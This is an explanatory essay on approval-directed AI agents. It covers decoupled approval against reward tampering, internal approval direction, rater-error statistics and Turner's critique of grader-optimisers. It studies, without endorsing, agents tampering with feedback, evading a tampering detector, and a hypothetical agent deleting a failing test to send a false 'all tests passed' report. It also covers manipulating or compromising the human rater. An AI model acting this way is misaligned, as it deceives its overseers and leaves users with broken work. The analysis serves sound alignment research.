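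The reader pointed out that it is hard to say how small an action is. Arthur might immediately cut the connection to the terminal, then spend months gaining control of the terminal. If no rating can arrive during that time, Arthur might learn to treat the whole operation as a single action. Christiano granted that learning from examples was by far the weakest version of his proposal.

### Decoupled approval

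Six years later, following earlier work by a colleague, researchers at DeepMind turned the idea into a training method. The earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, studied agents that may prefer a situation merely because a sensor error gives it a high reward. An agent that gets feedback only on what it has just done has no good way to discover such an error, because an action that corrupts the feedback also corrupts the feedback on that action.

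Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from a simple solution in which the agent describes each action to a person, who scores the description before the agent acts. The agent may still tamper, but by then it has already received an honest score for the tampering. This solution is impractical because the agent has to wait for a person at every step.

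Their method, decoupled approval, gets a similar result without the wait. At each step it does the following:

1. The agent draws two actions at random from its policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action. It draws them independently, so they will often differ.
2. It carries out one of them and asks the rater about the other.
3. It receives the rater's feedback on the action it asked about. The action it carried out may have corrupted this feedback.
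4. The training algorithm uses the feedback to adjust the probability of the action the agent asked about.

Suppose Arthur can WORK, which Hugh rates at 0.9, or TAMPER, which Hugh rates at 0.1 but which adds 5 to the rating Arthur receives. If Arthur gets feedback only on what he has done, he receives 0.9 for working and 5.1 for tampering, so training teaches him to tamper. Under decoupled approval, tampering still adds 5, but it does so regardless of which action he asked about. If he tampers half the time, he receives an average of 3.4 when he asks about WORK and 2.6 when he asks about TAMPER. The gap is 0.8 however often he tampers, even if he never does.

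Uesato and colleagues prove this for any number of actions. Write δ(k) for the rater's honest feedback on the queried action k, c for the corruption, and ∇log π(k) for the direction in which the policy must change to make k more likely. The expected update is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

The corruption forms a separate term because c depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of k. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. The last factor is therefore zero, and only the honest feedback remains.

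The proof assumes that tampering shifts the feedback on every action by the same amount, as in Christiano's example of the action that raises all ratings by 0.2. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback on themselves in particular. HACK is one, since it raises Hugh's rating of HACK by 0.9 and lowers his rating of NULL by 0.7. If Arthur hacks with probability p, and each hack wears off before the next decision, he receives on average 0.9 − 0.7p when he asks about NULL and 0.1 + 0.9p when he asks about HACK. These are the formulas from the 2014 exchange, except that p is now how often Arthur hacks instead of how likely he thinks hacking is. Training therefore makes hacking rarer if Arthur starts below 50% and more common if he starts above it.

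This fits Uesato and colleagues' suspicion that their method could still avoid tampering if self-aggrandizing actions are unlikely enough at every step. Ordinary training on approval would teach Arthur to hack from any starting point where he sometimes tries it, because he would see 0.9 for NULL and 1.0 for HACK. But if Hugh never recovered, the hacked Hugh would give all the ratings after a single early accident, and decoupling could not undo it.

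### The experiments

The researchers tested their method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door, which the agent can unlock by standing on a sensor. Picking up the large apple ends the episode. The agent receives its feedback as a number, represented by the distance between two movable blocks, so it can change its own feedback by pushing or throwing a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the number the feedback system had sent.

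They used two standard learning methods. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, while Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The agents trained on approval were myopic: they chose each action only for approval at that step. The rater was expected to take long-term consequences into account when scoring an action. A later method called MONA also relies on myopia.

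| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

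Most of the improvement came before decoupling, as the approval-trained agents already tampered much less than the standard agent and did so opportunistically. One of them would gather apples as intended until it came across a block, throw the block to raise its feedback, and go back to gathering. Because it was myopic, it had no reason to look for blocks. Decoupling then cut tampering to 6% with policy gradients. That matches the rate for the agent whose feedback never passed through the blocks. That agent had nothing to gain from moving them, so the remaining cases are probably accidents.

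Penalizing detected tampering failed. The detector caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it. But an agent trained to avoid the penalty learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. The penalty discouraged one kind of tampering but left the agent with just as much to gain from other kinds.

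In a second game, where the agent had to collect some objects and avoid others, decoupling made no visible difference. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, while every approval-trained agent, decoupled or not, tampered in 3% or fewer. The rater in this game, unlike the one in the apple game, had been trained to disapprove of tampering. The researchers also generated 1,000 artificial environments with ten states and four actions each. In every environment, the decoupled policy-gradient agent earned at least 80% of the points its rater would have earned, while the ordinary approval agent did so in only 35% of them.

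Choosing the action to take and the action to ask about independently was not enough for Q-learning. The researchers built a small example with a good action that deserved 1 and a bad action that deserved 0 but added 10 to the feedback when taken. When the agent favoured the bad action, it took and asked about that action more often. Questions about the bad action therefore tended to come when the feedback was inflated, which raised its estimated value. The researchers corrected this by giving more weight to feedback on actions the agent rarely asked about. With the correction, the agent favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 of 100 without it.

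These experiments are good evidence that the method removes the reward for moving the blocks. They provide little evidence about human raters, because the rater was a neural network that had learned the game from the true rewards. A person would find the job harder, since she would have to judge actions the agent had not taken, without seeing where they led.

### The errors that remain

The proof shows that training proceeds as if the rater's feedback had arrived uncorrupted, and it applies even when that feedback is wrong. In the earlier example, Hugh would rate Arthur's best action at 0.9 and misread a bad one as a 1. Decoupled approval would preserve this gap of 0.1 and steadily train Arthur to take the bad action. Uesato and colleagues assume accurate approval and leave the question of how to obtain it for future work. Everitt and colleagues likewise say that their designs leave open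 how to specify a good reward function.

OpenAI's robot hand would have been rated just as highly under decoupled approval. It never interfered with the evaluators or the record of their answers, and they would still have had only one camera angle if asked about a different clip from the one the robot had just produced.

With the false report on the forty contracts, the result depends on what Hugh sees when he gives his rating. If someone tells him that Arthur proposes to open twenty-five contracts and claim to have read forty, he will reject the plan, so asking for his judgement beforehand would prevent the deception. If he sees only the text of the report, he will rate it as highly now as he would later. The method therefore helps here only if Hugh gets an honest description of the action, and he depends on Arthur for that, since Arthur is the one who knows how many contracts he opened.

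In practice the present Hugh will usually be a learned model of Hugh, and Demski explains why such a model may learn the wrong thing. If people teach a system what bridge-building is by labelling examples, it could learn the intended concept or "whatever these people labelled as bridge-building". The second hypothesis always fits the labels at least as well, and it fits better wherever the people made a mistake. More examples can't rule it out, because nobody can label the same example both ways. A model trained on Hugh's ratings could likewise learn either what Hugh was trying to judge or what he entered. Demski suggests letting people evaluate the hypotheses themselves, for instance by asking about bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The system would then have to explain what it has learned in terms people can understand, which Demski expects to be another large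 problem.

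## Internal approval direction: being approved for approved reasons

Arthur can earn high ratings for actions Hugh has misread without interfering with Hugh or the dial. Christiano's 2014 essay on Arbital suggests a way to stop Arthur from looking for such actions, though the idea arose from a different problem. Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and he might do a calculation because it will help him predict them. He would then be pursuing a goal internally, even if his outward actions followed approval. Christiano proposed that Arthur could instead do the calculation because Hugh would rate doing it highly. An agent that chooses both its reasoning steps and its outward actions this way is internally approval-directed.

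Christiano added that Hugh might prefer this agent to one that maximises his approval, because it wouldn't try to exploit his mistakes. His reason takes one sentence: actions that win only reported approval don't lead to "approval for approved reasons". Spelled out, the argument is:

1. An internally approval-directed agent takes a step of reasoning only if it expects Hugh to rate that step highly.
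2. To exploit Hugh's mistakes, the agent must look for actions he would misjudge, or favour an action because he would misjudge it. Either of these is a step of reasoning.
3. Hugh would give that step a low rating.
4. The agent therefore doesn't take the step, and so doesn't exploit Hugh's mistakes.

This rules out exploiting errors on purpose, but Arthur may still accidentally come across an action that Hugh misreads. If Arthur predicts a rating for every possible action and takes the highest, he will pick the one Hugh misreads as a 1, whatever Arthur's motives. So Hugh has to care how Arthur gathers candidate actions, and should be wary of a method that considers every possible action.

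### A report with a failed test

Suppose Hugh asks Arthur to repair a shop's payment program and write a short report. Arthur makes the repair and runs 200 tests. One fails because the program refunds customers twice if they cancel on the last day of the month. Hugh will read the report but probably not the test log. He would give an approval rating of 0.6 to a report that mentions the failure and 0.9 to one that says every test passed. If he found out that Arthur had hidden a failure, he would give 0.

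An Arthur who maximises the rating he will receive might proceed like this:

1. He asks what the rating will depend on, and works out that Hugh will probably read only the report.
2. He drafts an honest report and predicts a rating of 0.6.
3. He looks for the sentence that lowers the rating most, and finds the one about refunds.
4. He considers deleting the failed test, so that the report can say "all tests passed" without contradicting the test file.
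5. He puts the chance that Hugh will find out at 5%. The expected rating is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.855.
6. Since 0.855 is more than 0.6, he deletes the test and sends the false report.

An internally approval-directed Arthur predicts, before each step, how Hugh would rate his taking it:

1. He could ask what Hugh needs to learn from the report, or which facts Hugh is unlikely to check. He expects Hugh to give 0.9 to asking what he needs and 0.05 to asking what he won't check, so he asks what Hugh needs.
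2. He recalls that the shop will start using the program on Friday and that Hugh must decide whether to delay it.
3. He lists the facts that bear on this decision, with the double refund at the top.
4. It occurs to him that the report would look better without the refund. He could work out whether Hugh would notice the omission, but he expects a 0.05 for doing so and drops the idea.
5. He writes a report that opens with the failed test, and Hugh gives it 0.6.

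This Arthur gives up a higher rating without comparing the two reports, because he took none of the steps that would have produced the false one. If someone handed him a false report and he chose between the two only by Hugh's predicted rating, he would send the false one, so he also has to make his final choice for approved reasons.

Arthur would also report the failure if he predicted the informed rating, since a Hugh who had read the log would mark down any attempt to hide it. Internal approval makes a difference when Hugh will judge the result without all the facts. But Hugh also needs facts to judge the steps. "Delete a line from the test file" sounds like routine maintenance, and he would object only if he knew why Arthur wanted to do it.

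### Steps that Hugh can judge

A reader of the 2014 essay objected that people don't approve of actions in isolation. If Arthur says he wants to move his foot, Hugh can think about it for hours without learning whether it is a good idea. Arthur might be starting to walk across the room to release a "nanovirus". Christiano replied that designers can apply approval to actions of any size, down to single bits sent to a motor, and should do so explicitly at the lowest level where this is practical. The reader thought this missed the point, and it doesn't resolve the difficulty, because Hugh has less information to judge by when the steps are smaller.

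Small steps do have an advantage. Another reader imagined Arthur describing every possible sequence of actions to a simulated Hugh, and finding one whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving. Christiano answered that Arthur will find such a sequence only if he searches over whole sequences and asks Hugh about each as a unit. If he asks about one action at a time, he can find only single actions that Hugh approves of. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, Rice takes this to mean that a series of actions can lead to trouble only if each action in it gets high approval. But it is still difficult to say what counts as a single action. Rice notes that Christiano sometimes treats something as large as "help me stay in control" as one, and an action that large could contain almost any plan.

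Steps therefore have to be too small to hide a plan, and Hugh needs enough context to see what they are for. Christiano's essay on Arbital offers three ways to give him that context. Hugh could have the time and resources to study Arthur's thoughts. Several imagined copies of Hugh could follow different stages of the reasoning and communicate with one another. Or Hugh could approve only internal changes that someone can explain to him, which would keep Arthur's thinking comprehensible. In the failed test example, a copy of Hugh who saw Arthur identify the damaging sentence could warn the copy who is about to judge the deletion. All three methods fail if what Hugh sees of Arthur's thinking leaves out the real reason for the deletion.

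It is also unclear whether many steps that Hugh understands can add up to something much cleverer than Hugh. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* raises this doubt about Christiano's later scheme for building a capable system out of many weaker agents. The critic doesn't see how many "not-so-bright agents" could produce powerful understanding unless they were in effect running a program none of them understood. The critic compares them to the person in the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. That person can't get the room to order the food he likes. If Hugh only confirms that Arthur followed each rule correctly, he is in much the same position, and his approval is no evidence of where the rules lead.

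Christiano replied that he was not arguing that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". In his view, a system goes wrong because of specific optimisation pressures inside it. He wanted to start with weak agents that have no such pressures, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding any, and repeat. On this view, Arthur would need both good steps and a way of combining them that does not amount to a search for high ratings.

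### Approved steps and approved results

Christiano claims that if Hugh is coherent, taking steps that Hugh rates highly leads to overall behaviour that Hugh would approve of, just as taking steps that maximise X leads to behaviour that maximises X. The comparison makes this sound easier than it is. An agent that maximises profit values each step by the final profit it expects, but Hugh's ratings of steps are tied to his rating of the result only if he considers where each step will lead.

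Suppose Hugh rates Arthur's rules for writing reports one at a time. He approves of keeping a report to one page, opening with what works, moving technical detail to an appendix, and leaving a problem out of the appendix until Arthur has finished investigating it. When Arthur follows all four rules, the failed test is left out of the report. Arthur never looked for anything Hugh would overlook, yet Hugh would be angry at the result. Hugh is incoherent in Christiano's sense, because he approves of each rule but rejects the report they produce together.

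Hugh could try to catch this by judging the finished report as well. But one of Christiano's readers worried that the AI could argue in a circle, convincing Hugh that its actions are fine because he would approve of its method, and that its method is fine because he would approve of its actions. To avoid this, Hugh needs separate grounds for the two judgements. He could judge the rules by what they would leave a reader believing, and the report by comparing it with the test log. As critics have objected, he may still misjudge a step in the same way he misjudges an action.

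### Predicting ratings without seeking them

Arthur still has to predict how Hugh would rate each step, and Christiano began with this prediction task. A predictor scored on accuracy is not rewarded for finding steps that Hugh would rate highly. If he would rate a step at 0.05, it should predict 0.05. But Arthur uses the predictions to choose his next step, and if he always takes the step with the highest predicted rating, he is still maximising a score.

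Rice collects several statements of this doubt. In one, a critic grants that Arthur might refrain from relentless maximising because Hugh disapproves of it, but objects that nobody has written down the mathematics Arthur would use instead. Without it, the critic can't tell whether the design will turn into maximising after all. The traced decision doesn't depend on the answer because Arthur chose from a handful of obvious questions. If he scored every question he could possibly ask, he would be searching Hugh's judgements of steps as thoroughly as the rating-maximiser searches Hugh's judgements of reports.

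Rice also records the worry that the best way to predict Hugh might involve creating something goal-directed inside Arthur, which could eventually overpower the part that follows approval. Christiano's essay on Arbital mentions a similar case, in which the simplest explanation of Hugh's ratings is a program that imitates them to influence Arthur. Such a program could predict correctly for a year and then give a 1 to the step it was steering Arthur toward. Christiano listed this among possibilities that mostly seemed "quite obscure" to him but were worth keeping in mind.

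He stated the general condition more plainly in the discussion of the essay, writing that trouble arises only "if there is a goal-directed level beneath the lowest approval-directed level". He wanted approval to guide the agent down to the lowest level where this makes sense, with ordinary algorithms and heuristics below that.

### Where the consulting stops

Approval direction has to stop at some lowest level, because Arthur can't check whether Hugh approves before moving each number from one part of the processor to another. Checking would itself involve moving numbers, each of which would need its own check, and Arthur would never get started. Christiano raises this regress and answers that goal direction also stops at some level. A chess program moves numbers because that is the next instruction, without any belief that this will help it win, but the programmer chose the instruction because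 she thought it would help.

An approval-directed agent can likewise follow instructions and simple heuristics without thinking about approval. Someone may have chosen them, or the agent may have learned them, because they lead to actions Hugh approves of. Christiano expects that using and refining such heuristics will together amount to doing what the user approves of.

Christiano gives an example from his own programming. He had written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, using a simple rule that performed only moderately well. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he would use and trained a model to predict his labels. The model would then choose a method, or prompt him for more labels when its confidence was low. He thought that components like this might already be easier to build than goal-directed ones, although there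 is much more data about cause and effect than about what a user approves of.

He concedes that the two kinds of agent would share many, perhaps most, of their heuristics. When deciding what a function should do next, he very often asks what he wants the end result to be. In these cases, he says, the difference lies in how the designers think about the whole system's behaviour and what they try to preserve as they build it.

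This explains how Arthur can get started, but it also weakens the argument that he won't exploit Hugh's mistakes. Suppose he could follow either of two heuristics without consulting Hugh, "put failed tests at the top" or "leave out failed tests". If his designers keep whichever heuristic earns higher ratings for finished reports, they will keep "leave out failed tests". Arthur will then hide failures without ever looking for something Hugh would misjudge, because his designers have already selected a heuristic that exploits Hugh's mistakes. The argument assumes that exploiting an error takes a step of reasoning that Hugh could reject, but Arthur takes no such step here. To prevent this, Hugh would have to judge the heuristics themselves.

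### Two standards for the parts

In his follow-up essay on Arbital, Christiano discussed how a system's parts relate to the whole. He used V(a) for Hugh's reflective rating of an action *a*. The designers could build every part to help the system choose an action with a high V. Or they could give each part i its own function Vᵢ, which measures how good Hugh would consider that part's output, and build the part to maximise Vᵢ.

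In the payment program example, one part of Arthur might decide which test results to pass on to the part that writes the report. If the designers judge the selecting part by V, it does well when the finished report gets a high rating, so it should hold back the failure. If they judge it by its own function instead, it should pass the failure on, because it does well when Hugh would consider its selection of results a good one. Hugh's approval of the step itself counts only when the parts have separate functions.

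Christiano preferred the separate functions wherever designers could implement them, but he noted that ordinary training might not keep them separate. Developers train neural networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from the final score to find how each connection affected it, then adjusts the connections to improve the score. He says this can be thought of as a simple heuristic for relating each part's own function to V. If the heuristic is too crude to capture the details of those functions, the designers may unintentionally judge the parts by V.

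He didn't think that would be a serious problem. If a part reasoned badly about how to pursue V, any bad action it led to would score badly, and the system could correct the fault over time. He offered one possible exception, extortion. Someone might run many copies of the unit that manages Arthur's memory in situations where forgetting an important fact earns a reward, and so threaten the unit into forgetting it. He took this less seriously than threats against the agent as a whole.

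His defence is a reasonable answer to the critics it was aimed at, who thought designers would first need a better theory of rational agency. But it doesn't address rater error, because a bad action scores well if Hugh misreads it. Parts that all serve V will then work together to find that action, even if each reasons perfectly.

### Whether Arthur would stay this way

An agent that wants X usually has a reason to keep wanting it, because it expects to get less X if it stops. Philosophers and AI researchers call this property reflective stability. Christiano says that whether an approval-directed agent is stable in this way depends on the rater. Hugh, the rater, decides whether Arthur, the agent, remains approval-directed by approving or disapproving of actions that would change how Arthur makes decisions.

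Suppose Arthur could work twice as fast if he stopped checking his reasoning and chose reports only by the rating he expects. Hugh would reject this change if he saw that the new Arthur would hide failed tests. But if Hugh were behind schedule and thought only about the speed, he might approve it, and Arthur would go ahead. The new Arthur would have no reason to propose changing back unless that improved his ratings. How well internal approval direction is preserved therefore depends on how well Hugh understands it.

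Christiano sees this openness to change as an advantage. An agent given the wrong goal may never correct the mistake, whereas an approval-directed agent can look for flaws in its own design if Hugh wants it to. It can even replace its rater. Goal-directed agents want to become wiser while their goals stay the same. Approval-directed agents, he writes, also want their overseers to become wiser while the overseers' values stay the same. A later reader pointed out that the new rater might be a manipulator who had talked Hugh into handing over the role. The reader suggested a prominent warning against changing the rater, perhaps with an exception if an outside observer agrees.

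Christiano also recommends that in high-stakes settings Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh, even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur will then also ask when he wrongly believes he knows. This rule clearly suits changes to how Arthur makes decisions or to his rater.

### From low levels to high ones

Christiano ended the 2014 essay with three large concerns. He thought the most important was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it, and he guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. In the discussion afterwards, he said his largest concern was whether high-level approval-directed behaviour would emerge from low-level approval-directed behaviour. He thought this might be more brittle than getting goal-directed behaviour from goal-directed parts.

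He didn't explain why, but part of the reason may be that parts that share a goal can make up for each other's failures. If one part of a chess program overlooks a threat, another part that is also trying to win has a reason to look for it. A part of Arthur that does only what Hugh would approve of at its own stage has no such reason, unless Hugh thinks to approve of checking the other parts' work.

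The 2014 essay also doubted that designers could get an approval-directed agent by searching through many possible agents and keeping those that behaved well. Christiano called this a black-box search, because the designers see how each candidate behaves but not how it works. They would have little data about approval and no control over the agent's inner workings. An agent that maximised reported approval in the tests might do something else afterwards, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction but humans don't reliably maximise it. In a note he added later, Christiano withdrew this conclusion and said that developers could probably produce approval-directed agents through a powerful black-box search or through gradient descent, the gradual adjustment used to train neural networks.

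Christiano's claims for internal approval became more modest. After he republished the essay in 2018, a reader wrote that he couldn't see how the approach would avoid errors in Hugh's ratings. Christiano answered that ideally Hugh should be smarter than the process generating the actions. He granted that even if that process is dumb, a search that goes far enough will find actions that Hugh misjudges. While discussing the purpose of internal approval, he remarked in passing that it was "not really relevant for prosaic AGI", his term for general AI that developers build with methods much like today's, without first discovering how intelligence works.

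The remark fits the way developers train such systems. They choose the data and the score, and gradient descent determines how the network computes its answer. No one chooses each calculation the network does, so no one can base that choice on whether Hugh would approve. Raters can grade the reasoning a model writes out, but that may not be the reasoning that produced its answer.

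## The objection that the rater's errors only move one level down

Internal approval direction protects Hugh only if he gives low ratings to bad steps of reasoning. The reader who questioned Christiano after the essay's republication in 2018 saw no reason to expect this. If Hugh misreads some actions, he will presumably misread some steps too, so having him rate steps just moves his errors one level down. The reader also doubted that Christiano had properly defined internal approval direction.

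In the payment program example, Hugh gave 0.05 to working out which facts he wouldn't check. But Arthur could do the same damage through a step that sounds sensible, without looking for anything Hugh would miss. Suppose the double refund was already in the program when Arthur started, and he considers removing tests that fail for reasons unrelated to his repair. Hugh might give this 0.8, because old failures make it harder to see whether a repair has worked. Arthur then removes the test that catches the double refund, reruns the others and truthfully reports that every test in the file passed.

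Christiano claimed only that such an agent wouldn't try to exploit Hugh's mistakes, and this version of Arthur doesn't try to. The shop will still refund customers twice, so what matters to Hugh is whether he judges steps more accurately than finished actions.

### Ten steps with three options each

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a job takes ten steps and Arthur has three options at each. Every option has a true value, which is the rating Hugh would give if he made no mistakes. His actual rating is the true value plus an error. The true value and the error are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so an option picked at random is worth 0 on average.

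The highest of three draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.846. Hugh's ratings combine two sources of variation, true value and error, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of three ratings averages 0.846 × 1.41, or about 1.20. True value and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each makes up half of that 1.20. Arthur therefore gains about 0.60 in true value and 0.60 in error at each step, or 6.0 of each over the whole job, and Hugh thinks the job went twice as well as it did.

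Here Arthur takes the option with the highest rating, and an option is more likely to come top if Hugh has overrated it. This effect, known as the optimiser's curse, arises even though Arthur isn't looking for mistakes.

Now suppose Arthur instead compares all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 whole paths through the job. If Hugh's rating of a path is the sum of his ratings of its steps, the highest-rated path takes the top-rated option at each step. Arthur therefore ends up on the same path and again gains 6.0 in true value and 6.0 in error. Asking Hugh about steps instead of whole paths has made no difference, as the reader feared.

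It does make a difference if Hugh is better at judging steps. If his errors have a standard deviation of s, the expected totals over ten steps are

true value: 8.46 / √(1 + s²)

error: 8.46 s² / √(1 + s²).

| Standard deviation of Hugh's errors | True value gained | Error collected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 15.1 |

If judging steps separately cuts Hugh's errors from 1 to 0.3, Arthur gets nearly all the value available and Hugh is only slightly too optimistic. If it raises them to 2, Hugh would have done better to judge the whole job. Both outcomes are plausible. Hugh can easily reject the step "work out what Hugh won't check", while the polished report it leads to might fool him. But he can't say much about a proposal to delete one line of a test file, and he might judge the finished report very well with the test log beside it.

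These are averages over many jobs. If one misconception distorted Hugh's judgement of every step in a job, the averages would stay the same, but his errors within that job would no longer tend to offset one another, so some jobs would go much worse than the table suggests.

### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are fairly benign. If Arthur considers more options, his ratings become more inflated, but he also finds better options. This changes if Hugh occasionally makes an enormous mistake, for instance because the description of an action is so persuasive that he would approve of anything it described. His errors are then heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict.

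As a crude version of this, suppose Hugh's errors are normal except that he wildly overrates one option in every 1,000. These errors vary in size and are so large that nothing else about the option affects its place in the ranking. If Arthur meets several such options, he picks the one with the largest error, and its true value is 0 on average. Over ten steps, he gains the following true value:

| Options at each step | Normal errors only | One enormous error per 1,000 options |
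|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 27.2 | About 0 |

When Hugh sometimes makes enormous errors, searching more widely helps at first, but the benefit then disappears. With 10,000 options at each step, Hugh wildly overrates about ten, and Arthur almost always picks one of those. Reducing Hugh's ordinary errors from 1 to 0.3 would not help in the last row, because the enormous errors now determine which options Arthur picks. Internal approval direction would help only if steps gave Hugh fewer opportunities for an enormous mistake than whole actions do.

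The result also depends on how good the best options really are. If brilliant options were as common as Hugh's enormous overestimates, and stood as far above the rest as those overestimates do, a very high rating would still be a good sign. The danger is greatest when Hugh can overrate an action by much more than the best action exceeds the average.

### Searching one step at a time

Christiano did expect single steps to give Arthur less room for manipulation. The ten-step job has only 30 options but 59,049 paths. Suppose one description in 10,000 would fool Hugh completely, whether it describes a step or a path, and these are scattered at random. Arthur has a 0.3% chance of coming across one if he asks Hugh about the options one at a time, and a 99.7% chance if he asks about every path.

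This supports Christiano's answer to the reader who worried that the description of a sequence of actions could brainwash a simulated Hugh. Christiano added that such a sequence would be harmful when Arthur described it to Hugh, but not necessarily when Arthur carried it out. For example, a series of motor commands might scramble the simulated Hugh's judgement but only make a real robot wave its arms.

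The same reader considered having Hugh approve of the search method first. Hugh could then refuse to let Arthur describe every possible action to him. But Arthur would need some way of choosing which methods to show Hugh, and Hugh would have to approve of that too, which the reader called a bootstrapping problem.

Dividing a task into steps also leaves Arthur free to search within each step. MONA, the later method that relies on myopia, trains an agent to maximise the sum of an immediate reward and a rating of what the step is likely to lead to. The reward mostly measures outcomes and is often zero for intermediate steps. David Lindner, who worked on the method, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that this doesn't prevent all bad behaviour. Within a single step, the agent may still have an incentive to seek high approval.

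### A rater smarter than the search

Christiano also answered that Hugh should be smarter than the process that generates the options, which is the idea behind amplification, his proposal to give the rater AI assistance. Another reader argued that even a small advantage might be enough, because the rater doesn't have to get everything right in advance. She can correct an approval-directed agent as it works, for instance when it relies too heavily on a rule of thumb. A human could therefore start with a weak AI and make the rater and the agent stronger together. The reader assumed that designers would first solve informed oversight, so that the agent had no information hidden from its rater.

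Rice adds that, in Christiano's view, the obviously catastrophic things a goal-directed agent might do would look obviously bad to the rater. This helps with an action such as seizing control of a power station, but not with a catastrophe that looks like routine maintenance.

A smarter Hugh makes fewer mistakes, and a less intelligent generator is worse at aiming for the mistakes he still makes. But Christiano granted that even a dumb generator will find them if it searches far enough. A child who knows nothing about locks can open a three-digit bicycle lock by trying all 1,000 combinations, however clever the lock's designer was. So the more options Arthur considers, the larger Hugh's advantage in intelligence has to be.

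### Doing what Hugh would most approve of

Some critics thought Christiano had brought back the danger he was trying to avoid. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating, and one reader asked whether the whole point had been to avoid that kind of goal-direction. The critic who asked for the mathematics of an alternative also objected that an approval-maximising agent still takes the highest-scoring action.

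Christiano discusses this worry in *In defense of maximization*. He imagines a human operator who reviews a small fraction of an AI's proposed actions in advance. The AI chooses each action to maximise the approval it would get if the operator reviewed it. He acknowledges that approval is only a proxy for the good consequences the operator wants, and that the two are most likely to diverge at the extremes. The highest-rated action might be one the operator has misunderstood so badly that its consequences look impossibly good. The most persuasive argument might work by exploiting human weaknesses. In an extreme case, merely viewing the proposal might compromise the operator's computer and give the AI control of the approval signal. Christiano says that an approval-maximiser actively looks for such failures, and that it would be unfortunate to build a system that does so.

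Christiano is nevertheless less worried than his critics. Because the AI maximises approval of actions instead of outcomes, its designers need to deal only with things like deliberate misunderstandings and attacks on the operator, not every strange future that technically satisfies a goal. He thinks this is much easier, and he may be right, but deliberate misunderstandings are what the critics are worried about.

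He also expects the operator to have help from AI systems about as capable as the one she is reviewing. They could point out misunderstandings, raise the strongest objections to a proposal, or correct her reasoning. She might moderate an argument between two agents with rival proposals instead of judging a single proposal. Each agent would then have a reason to expose the other's tricks, but also to use tricks of its own, so this works best if tricks are easier to expose than to invent.

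Some attacks would succeed before anyone could object, such as the proposal that compromises the computer. To guard against these, Christiano suggests having slightly weaker AI systems look for faults in the review process beforehand. They would find many, but a stronger system might still find one they missed.

His last safeguard is internal approval direction, which he recommends "if possible". The operator would try not to approve of reasoning that looks for ways to fool her, even if that reasoning would maximise approval. The consultation has to stop somewhere, and he expects that to be at routines weaker than the operator, where he thinks the problem is smaller and more familiar. He describes such an agent as doing whatever "we would most approve of" instead of maximising. But something must still compare the possible steps to find the most approved one, so the critics still don't get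 the different rule they asked for.

The table of enormous errors suggests that a different rule may not be necessary. Arthur always takes the top-rated option in that table, and he loses almost nothing to the errors when he has three options at each step, but everything when he has 10,000. Designers could limit how many options he considers, or build a quantiliser, which picks at random from the better-rated options. Either would make Arthur less capable. A very capable Arthur who considers only a few options has to be good at thinking of them, so much depends on what he has learned to look for.

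Christiano says he has no credible, concrete scenario in which the maximising itself seems especially problematic, and that his safeguards seem plausibly sufficient. He would still prefer agents that don't use their ingenuity to exploit their users. The biggest open question for him is how far approval can organise what happens inside an AI system.

### Turner's argument about graders

The AI researcher Alex Turner made a much stronger objection in 2022. He considered designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. He called the actor a grader-optimiser if its main or only goal was to increase the grader's score. Such an actor has a reason to search for plans that fool the grader, because it values a plan that only looks excellent as much as an excellent one.

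In the ten-step illustration, Arthur found overrated options by chance. If Hugh overrated only one option in a billion, a random search would almost never find it. Turner's actor, however, can study what the grader tends to misjudge and work out where to look, so a sufficiently intelligent actor can easily find even extremely rare errors.

Turner's argument applies even if the actor tampers with nothing. The score could be the rating that Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it, which the actor has no way to tamper with. Remedies for tampering therefore don't solve the problem. Turner also distinguishes grader-optimisers from agents whose developers merely score their behaviour during training. Those scores change how the agent thinks, but the agent may not end up caring about scores.

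Turner illustrates the difference with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing things that she would evaluate as working hard. If he cares about her evaluation, he has a reason to find something she would mistake for hard work. Turner then imagines that the boy cares about working hard, and arrives at school to find his friends talking about Fortnite. He realises that he'll be distracted in maths class if he stays with them, so he makes an excuse and leaves. He evaluates his options in order to learn, and has no interest in finding a plan that merely looks like hard work.

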